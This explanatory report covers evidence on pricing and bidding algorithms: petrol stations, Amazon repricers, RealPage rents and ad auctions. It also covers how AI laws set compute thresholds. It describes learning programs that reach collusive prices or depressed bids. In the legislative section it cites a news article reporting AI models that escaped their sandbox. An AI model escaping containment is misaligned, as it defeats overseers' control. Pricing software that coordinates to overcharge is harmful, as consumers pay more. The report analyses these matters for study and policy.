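Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations must report every price change in real time, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) draws on a detailed record of prices before and after the software arrived. The record doesn't show which stations bought the software, so the paper uses sudden changes in how a station set its prices as a sign of adoption.

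Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers used four markers of automated pricing: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil price shocks, and how strongly it reacted to local weather shocks. For each marker, they found the week with the sharpest break in the station's behavior. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

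Owners who adopt new software may differ from those who don't, since an ambitious manager might have raised margins anyway. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They used the brand's share because a head office that subsidizes the software affects many stations at once, regardless of conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

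Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with rivals nearby. This suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just forecasting demand better, since better forecasts should also have raised margins at stations without rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

The pattern held up better than the numbers behind it. In a January 2021 working paper, Assad and colleagues had used three markers, one of which was the average size of price changes:

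| | 2021 working paper | Accepted paper, as summarized in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average rise in margins | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every station adopted | about 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The abstract of Ershov's July 2024 talk, posted by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gives the last figure as 30%. In the working paper, the 38% rise was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

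Changing the markers used to identify adopters cut their number by a third, so at least one version of the method must have misclassified many stations. A brand's head office could also have changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effect of the new policy. The check on stations without rivals makes this less likely, but doesn't rule out a policy aimed at local competitors.

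The working paper has some evidence of learning. Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithms. The stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Programs that slowly learn that undercutting is unprofitable would behave like this. Programs with a fixed price-matching rule might too, if the vendor added the rule in a later update. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they couldn't see which software each station used. If both stations bought the same product, its vendor may have had data from both.

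### Faster rules

Fast repricing can raise prices without any learning. Suppose one of the two shops from the earlier example sets its price once a week, while the other has software that responds within minutes. The software follows a fixed rule. If the slow shop charges p, the fast shop charges its best reply, (12 + p)/4.

If the slow shop charges €4, the fast shop does too, and each earns €32 a week. If the slow shop charges €4.29, the software raises the fast shop's price to €4.07, and the slow shop earns €32.14 and the fast shop €33.15. The slow shop would have earned only €31.84 if the fast shop had stayed at €4, so its increase is profitable only because the software predictably raises the fast shop's price too. Both prices are then above the competitive benchmark, though neither shop punishes the other or gives up any profit to cooperate.

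Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, developed the general theory and looked for the pattern among five large US retailers, including Amazon and Walmart. They collected hourly online prices for allergy drugs from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual.

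As in the example, the faster sellers were cheaper. For identical products, the retailer that updated its prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. This gap is weak evidence that speed raised prices, because the fastest retailer may have had lower costs or customers who compare prices more. Brown and MacKay never observed the same retailers without their software. They estimated the harm with a model fitted to the data, in which differences in speed and automatic responses raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

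An Australian court case provided a better test. The country's five major petrol retailers shared station prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private platform, Informed Sources. The competition regulator took them to court in 2014, and one retailer left the platform as part of the settlement. The platform's operator then collected that retailer's prices by hand and passed them to the other four, so they could still react to its prices even though it could no longer react quickly to theirs.

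Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened, although the regulator had expected the settlement to increase it. In a 2023 draft, Byrne and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at the retailer that left and by 3.4 cents at the others, increases of roughly 50%. The retailer that left lost a third of its market share, but its profit rose by 4%, and its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77%.

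This strongly supports Brown and MacKay's theory, because the change came from a legal settlement and the researchers had daily prices for individual stations. It doesn't show that everyone would have been better off with the old arrangement. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a study in which Melbourne retailers used the same platform to coordinate, and their margins rose by about 30%. Neither result depends on learning programs, since people with fast data on their rivals could do the same.

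Speed doesn't explain the German results very well. If one fast station were enough to raise margins, they should have risen where only one of two stations adopted an algorithm, and they didn't. Brown and MacKay suggest that the cause in Germany may be collusion, or automatic pricing rules at both stations.

### A fixed rule against a learner

A fast pricing rule can do more harm if its owner is willing to leave it unchanged. Suppose the fast shop's software instantly matches whatever the slow shop charges. When both charge p, the slow shop sells 12 − p units and earns p × (12 − p), so it earns the most by charging €6, the joint monopoly price.

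The slow shop's owner doesn't need to understand any of this. Raising the price from €4 to €4.10 increases the shop's profit from €32 to €32.39, which is a reason to try a slightly higher price. A simple learning algorithm given only its own price and profit would reach €6 in the same way. With the slow shop at €6, the fast shop could earn €40.50 by dropping its price to €4.50, but its owner must resist doing so because the slow shop would then have no reason to stay at €6.

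In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show that one firm with a fast algorithm and a lasting commitment to it can raise prices even if its rival cares only about immediate profit. They call this coercion, and in some cases it leaves consumers worse off than if the two firms had colluded. In their simulations, prices rose quickly when the rival was a simple learner.

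Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, without relying on a difference in speed. In their simulations, a seller facing a learning program often earned more with a simple rule than with a learning program of its own. Two learners disrupt each other's experiments and tend to get stuck at intermediate prices. A seller with a fixed rule is a stable rival, so the learner can find that high prices are the most profitable.

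Combining learning programs with simple pricing rules raised prices in markets with up to five sellers, where learning programs alone usually failed to. But when the products were close substitutes, the combination produced repeated price wars instead. These results come from theory and simulation, and it is unclear how often real sellers end up in such pairs. The results suggest that a survey that counts only learning programs could miss the simple rules that help those programs reach high prices.

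### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

On Amazon, many independent merchants sell identical products and hire repricing companies to adjust their prices. A typical rule slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches a floor the merchant has chosen. When two competing merchants use such rules, their prices soon fall to the floor.

Some merchants therefore use a rule that periodically resets the price upwards. Suppose two sellers undercut each other by 10 cents at a time, and one of them goes back to €15 whenever the price reaches €10. The other's rule then sets its price at €14.90, and the undercutting starts again. If each step lasts equally long, the average price is about €12.50, compared with €10 without the resets. These two rules keep the price within a range that buyers might not question, unlike the rules behind the $23 million book.

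Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that merchants who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Market prices eventually rose by 11.4% where a merchant adopted a resetting rule and there were fewer than six serious competitors. If both market-price changes happened to the same product, its price would end up within 1% of where it started, but this is only a rough comparison because the two estimates cover different sets of products.

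Musolff's model implies that prices could rise much further if more merchants adopted resets, with the average price over a cycle reaching the monopoly price. This is a forecast, and resets were fairly rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool. Merchants also choose when to start repricing, perhaps because they expect the market to change, which makes the tools' effect harder to isolate. So far, the best-supported effect of these tools on Amazon is an initial fall in prices.

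Algorithm use may also affect prices through advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studied sellers whose programs set both prices and advertising, and found that the link between algorithm use and higher prices weakened as shoppers' search costs rose. This may be because sellers whose programs compete less for advertising have lower costs to pass on.

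### RealPage and apartment rents

The largest estimates of harm come from US rental housing, but they concern shared software, not independent learning. RealPage sells landlords and their management companies a program, originally called YieldStar, that recommends rents. The program combined a building's own records with rent data from other subscribers to forecast demand and estimate how tenants would respond to a change in rent. It then recommended a rent for each type of apartment, which managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of the time. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the data included rivals' private transactions and that the company made recommendations laborious to reject. They settled in 2025.

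RealPage's software could use pooled data to recommend the most profitable rent for each building on its own, or the higher rents that would be most profitable for all its users together. The two calculations use different elasticities of demand, the percentage of tenants lost when rent rises by 1%. A building that raises its rent alone loses many tenants to its neighbors, but it loses fewer if the neighbors raise theirs too, because fewer tenants have somewhere cheaper to go. RealPage has not published its full method, so outsiders can't check which elasticity it used.

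Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to infer the answer from rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They identified users of RealPage's YieldStar and of a competing product, LRO, from old industry surveys, press releases and social media. RealPage bought LRO in 2017 but apparently kept the two systems separate through 2019.

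The software made rents more responsive to market conditions. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used it charged less than comparable buildings and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and left more apartments empty. Coordination can't explain the lower rents in the recession, because it would have kept rents up, but either coordination or greater responsiveness could explain the higher rents in the recovery.

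They therefore compared neighborhoods. If the software only helped landlords respond to demand, wider use should move its users' rents and occupancy in the same direction. Instead, users charged higher rents and had more vacancies in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same product. Use of the other product had no significant effect. Coordination among users of one product would explain this, but so would a local rise in costs.

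To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim modeled how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They calculated what landlords' costs must have been if each landlord maximized its own profit, and if users of the same software maximized their joint profit. They then tested which set of costs was more believable. Before the 2017 purchase, the assumption of joint profit maximization fitted better for both products. They found no significant evidence that users of different products coordinated.

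They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. They put the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, but $25 a month for the 4.2 million apartments they cite comes to about $1.26 billion.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, estimated a much larger cost of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. According to the report's appendix, the calculation starts from two elasticities in an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for the whole market. It uses values in between for groups of landlords, depending on their share of apartments.

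A simplified version shows where the 4% comes from. In a standard pricing model, the most profitable markup, as a share of rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity. For a single building that is 1/4.79, or 20.9%. A group with a quarter of the apartments has an elasticity of about 4.08, which gives 24.5%. The difference is 3.6% of rent.

The CEA assumed that coordination happened, citing the earlier study, and calculated what it would cost, so its figure is not further evidence of coordination. It calls $3.8 billion a lower bound because other landlords may also raise their rents when software users do. The figure is a lower bound only if coordination did happen and the elasticities are accurate. The CEA acknowledges in the appendix that the elasticities don't vary with the level of rents, although in theory they should.

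High occupancy may be one reason Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is so much smaller. A nearly full building can't take in many tenants from a neighbor that raises its rent, according to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. Each landlord then risks losing fewer tenants to its rivals, so it has less to gain from coordinating with them.

Calder-Wang and Kim recorded each building's management company as of 2019 and applied it to earlier years, so they probably counted some buildings as using the pricing software before they did. They argue that this error would hide coordination rather than create a false sign of it. They also say their test can't show how the coordination arose or whether it was illegal, because they had no access to the software.

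Even when rents closely fit a model of joint profit maximization, the cause may be something other than coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (January 2026 draft) that pooled data can change rents even when every landlord still pursues only its own profit. A landlord who learns from other buildings' records that demand is strong may raise the rent without expecting neighboring landlords to refrain from undercutting.

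## Learning bidders in auctions, from 2021

When shops or landlords compete less, their customers pay more. In an auction the buyers name the prices, so when they compete less, they bid lower and the seller earns less. Most research on learning bidders concerns online advertising, where a website auctions ad space each time someone opens a page and advertisers' software has milliseconds to bid.

### First-price and second-price auctions

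Suppose an ad space is worth $1 to one advertiser and $0.50 to another, and each submits one bid without seeing the other's. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. An advertiser's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid its true value. The first advertiser bids $1, wins and pays $0.50.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the first advertiser would make no profit by bidding $1. If the advertisers know each other's values, the second will bid up to $0.50 and the first will bid just above that. The seller again receives about $0.50.

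The seller also earns the same on average in both formats when advertisers know only their own values. Suppose there are two advertisers, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1. In a second-price auction, the seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages $0.33. In a first-price auction, the equilibrium is for each advertiser to bid half their value, or (N − 1)/N of it when there are N bidders. The higher value averages $0.67, so the winner again pays $0.33 on average. Economists call this revenue equivalence. It requires that advertisers maximize profit, have independent values and bid at the equilibrium, which is the competitive benchmark for an auction.

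Display advertising (banners and videos on websites) moved from second-price to first-price auctions around this time. Google switched its Ad Manager exchange in 2019 but, according to its *Simplifying programmatic*, left auctions on Google Search and YouTube unchanged. It finished switching AdSense, another service for website owners, on 17 November 2021. In *Moving AdSense to a first-price auction*, Wong (2021) told those owners that their earnings would probably not change, as revenue equivalence implies. But some exchanges reported significant losses after switching, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023). By 2022, automated real-time auctions handled more than 90% of spending on display ads.

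### Q-learners that drift to low bids

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated first-price and second-price auctions in which two Q-learning programs learned by bidding repeatedly against each other. The item was always worth 1 to each program. Bids could range from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and each program had an even chance of winning a tie. Full competition would bring both bids to 0.95, or possibly 0.90 in a first-price auction.

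The programs stored no history, so each kept only 19 estimates, one for each bid. The discount factor was 0.99. Every estimate started above the most that any bid could earn, which made the programs try all the bids before settling on one. They also chose bids at random 2.5% of the time at first, and less often later. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each format, with a million auctions in each.

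In the second-price auctions, both programs ended up bidding 0.95. In the first-price auctions, they also ended up bidding the same amount as each other, but it was much lower and varied widely from run to run. The seller's average revenue in these auctions was 0.24. In a longer simulation where the programs never stopped exploring, the first-price bids kept moving among several low levels.

For example, suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns only 0.325 on average, slightly less than when both bid 0.30, and with some luck both return to 0.30. This resembles the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found between pricing programs.

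In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It gains nothing by staying just above the rival, so the rival may have to bid much higher to outbid it. First-price and second-price auctions also differ when bids are high. If both programs are bidding 0.95 and one lowers its bid to 0.60, the other can profit in a first-price auction by dropping to 0.65. In a second-price auction, it already pays only 0.60, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

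Banchio and Skrzypacz checked other explanations, including that the second-price auction is easier to learn because one bid is best whatever the rival does. When they made the winner pay a mixture of the two bids, no single bid was always best, but the programs still bid competitively if the losing bid counted for nearly all of the price. Second-price programs that started at low bids didn't stay there, provided they explored enough. Pushing their exploration towards lower bids did produce bids below the competitive level.

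These programs don't remember the previous auction, so they can't have learned to punish each other. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* similarly attributes such results to statistical errors in Q-learning. The seller still loses about three quarters of the competitive revenue.

Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the researchers raised the discount factor to 0.999. A minimum price of 0.20 did little except remove the outcomes below it.

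Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won was much more effective. A program that knows this can update all 19 estimates after every auction. The bidders then competed, as the pricing programs did when they updated their estimates for every price, and bids rose to around 0.90. Google began giving bidders the same information when it changed Ad Manager to first-price auctions.

The remedy's effect depends on how the programs use the information. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a program with memory could instead use it to monitor a rival, for example in a scheme where the two take turns winning.

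### No-regret bidders and their owners

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found almost the opposite pattern with another kind of mutual learner. Their programs used a no-regret rule called multiplicative weights. After each auction, the program calculates what every bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid, then becomes more likely to choose the bids that would have done well. One owner valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The table compares the average prices with those from Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations:

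| Programs and values | Competitive price | First-price result | Second-price result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, both values 1 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Multiplicative weights, values 1 and 0.5 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0.27 |

In the second-price auction, the program with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the other program earns nothing at any bid it is allowed to make, so it no longer gets feedback that favors 0.5 over 0.1. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and they set the price. Bidding one's true value is still an equilibrium, but the losing program doesn't learn to do it.

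An advertiser can exploit this by entering a false value into its own bidding software. Suppose an ad space is worth $0.40 to one advertiser and $0.50 to its rival. If both enter their true values, the first advertiser's program keeps losing and the advertiser gains nothing. If the first advertiser enters $1 instead, its program wins almost every auction, even though the space is worth more to the rival. The first advertiser pays $0.27 on average, for a gain of $0.13 each time it wins.

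The lie can lose the first advertiser money, because the average price is slightly more than half of what the rival reports. If the rival also exaggerates and reports $0.80, the first advertiser pays more than $0.40 for something worth $0.40. In a first-price auction, the same lie loses money even if the rival is honest, because the program pays about $0.50.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that bidders in first-price auctions do best by telling their bidding programs their true values, if the programs' bidding settles into a stable pattern. The proof covers a large class of no-regret programs, those that rarely choose a bid with a poor record. The result doesn't hold for every first-price format. In their simulation of an auction of two ad slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other, one advertiser did best by exaggerating its value as much as possible and the other by understating its value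 a little. The seller's share of the total value fell to 11%, compared with 31% when both were honest.

Having no regret doesn't guarantee competition even with one slot. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which two programs, each with a value of 1, make equal bids that are 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. The average price is about 0.46, and each program earns about 0.271 per auction. The best fixed bids would do slightly worse:

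| Fixed bid | Share of auctions won | Profit per win | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Just above 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Just above 0.64 | 3/4 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Just above 0.73 | all | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Neither program has any regret, yet the seller gets less than half the competitive price. Programs designed to follow this pattern could sustain it, but Kolumbus and Nisan don't suggest that ordinary programs would arrive at it.

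### How often learners compete

Bichler and colleagues reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids and showed that they disappear easily. With exploration held constant, two Q-learners that started with high estimates kept returning to low bids, while two that started with estimates of zero reached the competitive level. Bids also rose when the programs gave less weight to the future, when their settings differed from each other, and when there were more bidders.

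Removing memory eliminated nearly all the extra profit in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment but didn't prevent low bids here. Starting values may also help explain this difference, because the pricing programs started with more modest estimates, based on a rival that chose prices at random.

Using different algorithms also helped bidders reach the competitive level. A Q-learner and Exp3, a no-regret bandit algorithm, both reached it when they faced each other, as did most other pairs of common algorithms. A few pairs that included particular Q-learners stayed below it. Exp3 also learned the equilibrium when three bidders' values changed at random from auction to auction, which is closer to real advertising, but it took up to ten million auctions.

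Given these results, low bids are unlikely to be the normal outcome when independently chosen programs compete in first-price auctions. The results are less reassuring if many advertisers use the same software with the same settings. Bichler and colleagues studied a stable market because they reasoned that collusion would be even less likely in a changing one. That is plausible, but their simulations didn't test it.

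Theory increasingly supports the competitive result, but under stronger assumptions than no regret. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) considers programs that also have no swap regret, meaning they couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one bid with another. The four-bid pattern fails this test because both programs bid 0.46 in the same auctions, and either could have won all of those auctions instead of half by replacing 0.46 with 0.47.

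Ipsen and Skoulakis proved that such programs bring revenue close to the second-highest value, and gave a worst-case bound on how many auctions this takes. With bids in steps of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 10¹² auctions, ignoring constant factors, which would take 32 years at one auction per millisecond. Their simulations converged faster.

Many practical programs don't have this stronger property. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, studied gradient learners, which repeatedly shift their bidding a little in whatever direction would have raised profit. Standard no-regret theory allows such learners to end far from the equilibrium, but in experiments they usually end near it. The researchers showed that the way these learners adjust rules out many of the other outcomes the theory allows. In many of the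 auctions they examined, the remaining outcomes got closer to the equilibrium as the steps between bids became smaller. There is still no full proof of convergence. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) shows that for another class of learners, which avoid bids that have done poorly in the past, convergence can depend on how many bidders share the highest value.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, updated March 2026) varied many of these assumptions at once. When the bidders were Q-learners with constant values, the auction format had, on average, almost no effect on revenue. The number of bidders had the largest effect, about 11% of average revenue. When the bidders were contextual bandits, which also use information about each auction, second-price auctions earned more.

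### Bidding for a return instead of a profit

All of these programs maximize profit, but many advertisers give a bidding firm a fixed budget and judge the firm by the return on each dollar. This changes how a program should bid, even when no rival learns.

Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1, and the space is worth $1. In a first-price auction, a bid of $0.50 wins half the time and earns $0.50 when it wins, for an average profit of $0.25. A bid of $0.20 wins only a fifth of the time, for an average profit of $0.16. But the lower bid returns 400% when it wins, compared with 100% for the higher bid, so its average return per auction is 80% instead of 50%. A program that maximizes average return therefore bids lower than one that maximizes average profit.

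In second-price auctions, a program that maximizes return still does best by bidding its true value, so revenue equivalence fails. When Bichler and colleagues paired a return-maximizing bidder with a profit-maximizing one, switching from second-price to first-price auctions cut equilibrium revenue by up to 30%. The loss shrank as competition increased. An exchange that loses revenue after such a switch therefore can't conclude from the loss alone that its bidders are colluding.

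Software that spreads a budget over many auctions can mislead investigators in the same way. Rawat found that it can bid low enough to look like collusion. With this software, first-price auctions earned more than second-price ones, while the reverse was true for contextual bandits. Switching to second-price auctions to stop supposed collusion could therefore reduce revenue further.

### What the one-half bound means

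Ad platforms also offer autobidding, in which an advertiser sets a goal and a few limits and software chooses the bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) reports strong adoption. A typical instruction is to win as much value as possible while keeping total spending at or below the total value won. The software can therefore overpay for one ad if it got another cheaply.

In a second-price auction, such software can multiply every ad's value by the same factor and bid the result. A factor of 1 would maximize profit but usually isn't best for meeting the advertiser's goal, as *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) explains.

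For example, suppose a travel page is worth $1 to advertiser A and nothing to advertiser B, while a recipe page is worth $0.10 to A and $1 to B. Giving each page to the advertiser that values it more would create $2 of value. If A's software multiplies each value by 11, it bids $11 for the travel page and $1.10 for the recipe page. B's software bids $1 for the recipe page, so A wins both, paying nothing for the travel page and $1 for the recipe page.

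A spends $1 and gets $1.10 of value, which meets its target. B's software can't outbid A without paying $1.10 for something worth $1 to B. Neither program can improve its result, so this is an equilibrium, but it creates only $1.10 of value, 55% of the maximum. The less A values the recipe page, the closer that share gets to 50%.

The share can't fall below one half at any equilibrium of this kind. Economists call this worst-case ratio the price of anarchy. Aggarwal and colleagues proved the bound for second-price auctions in 2019, and *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) reports the same bound for first-price auctions. For second-price auctions, *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) adds the condition that bidders avoid any strategy that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. Without this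 condition, the share could fall to zero.

The bound describes the worst equilibrium, so it doesn't predict that half the value will disappear. It measures the advertisers' value rather than the seller's revenue, and it doesn't show that learning programs will reach an equilibrium. It also depends on the advertisers' limits. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) finds that if advertisers have budgets as well as return targets, the worst case for any auction without a random element is no better than 1/n with n bidders, or 10% with ten.

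*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) notes that choosing the winner partly at random can improve on one half when there are two bidders. Minimum prices can raise both revenue and value, but *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) reports that under either standard format, advertisers may still gain by misreporting their goals to the software. Even approximating the best equilibrium is computationally hard, according to *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026).

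### Agencies that bid for rivals

The strongest field evidence of lower auction revenue comes from advertisers that bid through shared vendors. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019) studied marketing agencies that bid for advertisers in Google's search auctions. Agencies handled about 75% of the ad slots in the study's data, and most agencies belonged to one of seven networks.

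A shared agency can lower prices without any learning. In one of the researchers' examples, three advertisers bid 4, 3 and 1 in a second-price auction. If each uses a different agency, the first wins and pays 3. If the first two share an agency, it can withhold the bid of 3, and the first pays 1. An agency can also divide up search terms so that its clients stop bidding on one another's brand names. This is generally legal if the agency acts on its own, but not if the advertisers agree among themselves to do it.

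To measure the effect, Decarolis and Rovigatti used data on nearly 40 million keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Agencies may be drawn to search terms that are already becoming more valuable, which could bias a simple comparison. They therefore studied changes in concentration caused by agency mergers, which were too large to result from trends in any one group of search terms.

In markets affected by a merger, concentration rose by an average of 245 points on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A merger between two agencies with 11% of the market each would cause about the same increase. The researchers estimated that this increase reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%, mainly through lower prices per click.

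This estimate covers only the short run. Google can respond by raising minimum prices. Platforms can also offer bidding software directly to advertisers, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the study. The auction's rules also matter. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) found in theory that shared agencies do less damage under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Facebook used, than under the generalized second-price auction used for search ads. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each winner for the value that other bidders lose because of the winner's bid.

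It is less clear that the public loses when ad revenue falls. Google earned 75 to 80% of US search advertising revenue in 2016–2018, and Decarolis and Rovigatti present the agencies as a partial counterweight to its market power. Shoppers may benefit if advertisers pass on their savings. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Q-learning sellers could end up charging shoppers less than the competitive price. But a website that depends on advertising would have less money to pay for articles.

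## How compute and capability thresholds were written and what fell below them, 2023 to 2026

Programs that set petrol prices and bid for advertising space were already common when governments wrote their first rules for advanced AI. Governments aimed those rules at far larger models, so it is fair to judge the rules first by how well they cover those models. By the end of 2026, there was good evidence that the rules missed some of the most capable ones.

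### The first compute thresholds

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOPs) | Other test of size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |

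President Biden signed the US order on 30 October 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, a company training a model above the threshold had to notify the federal government and report how it protected the model's weights (its learned numbers) from theft. The company also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls the order the first "living example" of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it, along with many other orders, when he took office.

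The EU set its threshold at a tenth of the American one and attached more duties to it. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. But the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that used less compute.

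Even a simple count of training compute requires deciding what to include. Under a recital in the EU Act, the count covers all computation that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training, often on a narrower task) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They note that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If so, neither way of counting captures much of what those improvements add.

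### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in February 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year, and to maintain a way to shut a model down. The bill would also have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used enough compute and cost over $10 million. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027.

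Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message.

Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the report's approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what the companies report. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, follows this approach.

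SB 53 requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner in an emergency. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state risk assessments, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review.

SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as the bill Newsom had vetoed for covering only large models. Legislators narrowed SB 53 as it advanced. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits planned from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation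 as technology changed, but legislators removed that power.

California's legislature recognized that the threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) might miss some risks. The law's opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws, and *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring both states. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also notes that the RAISE Act and SB 53 regulate only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

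### What the laws count as a risk

The law applies to a developer once its model passes a threshold, but the law's definition of risk determines what the developer must look for.

The EU Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely. The definition covers many kinds of harm, but only when they come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so two shops' pricing programs could overcharge a whole country without creating a systemic risk in this sense.

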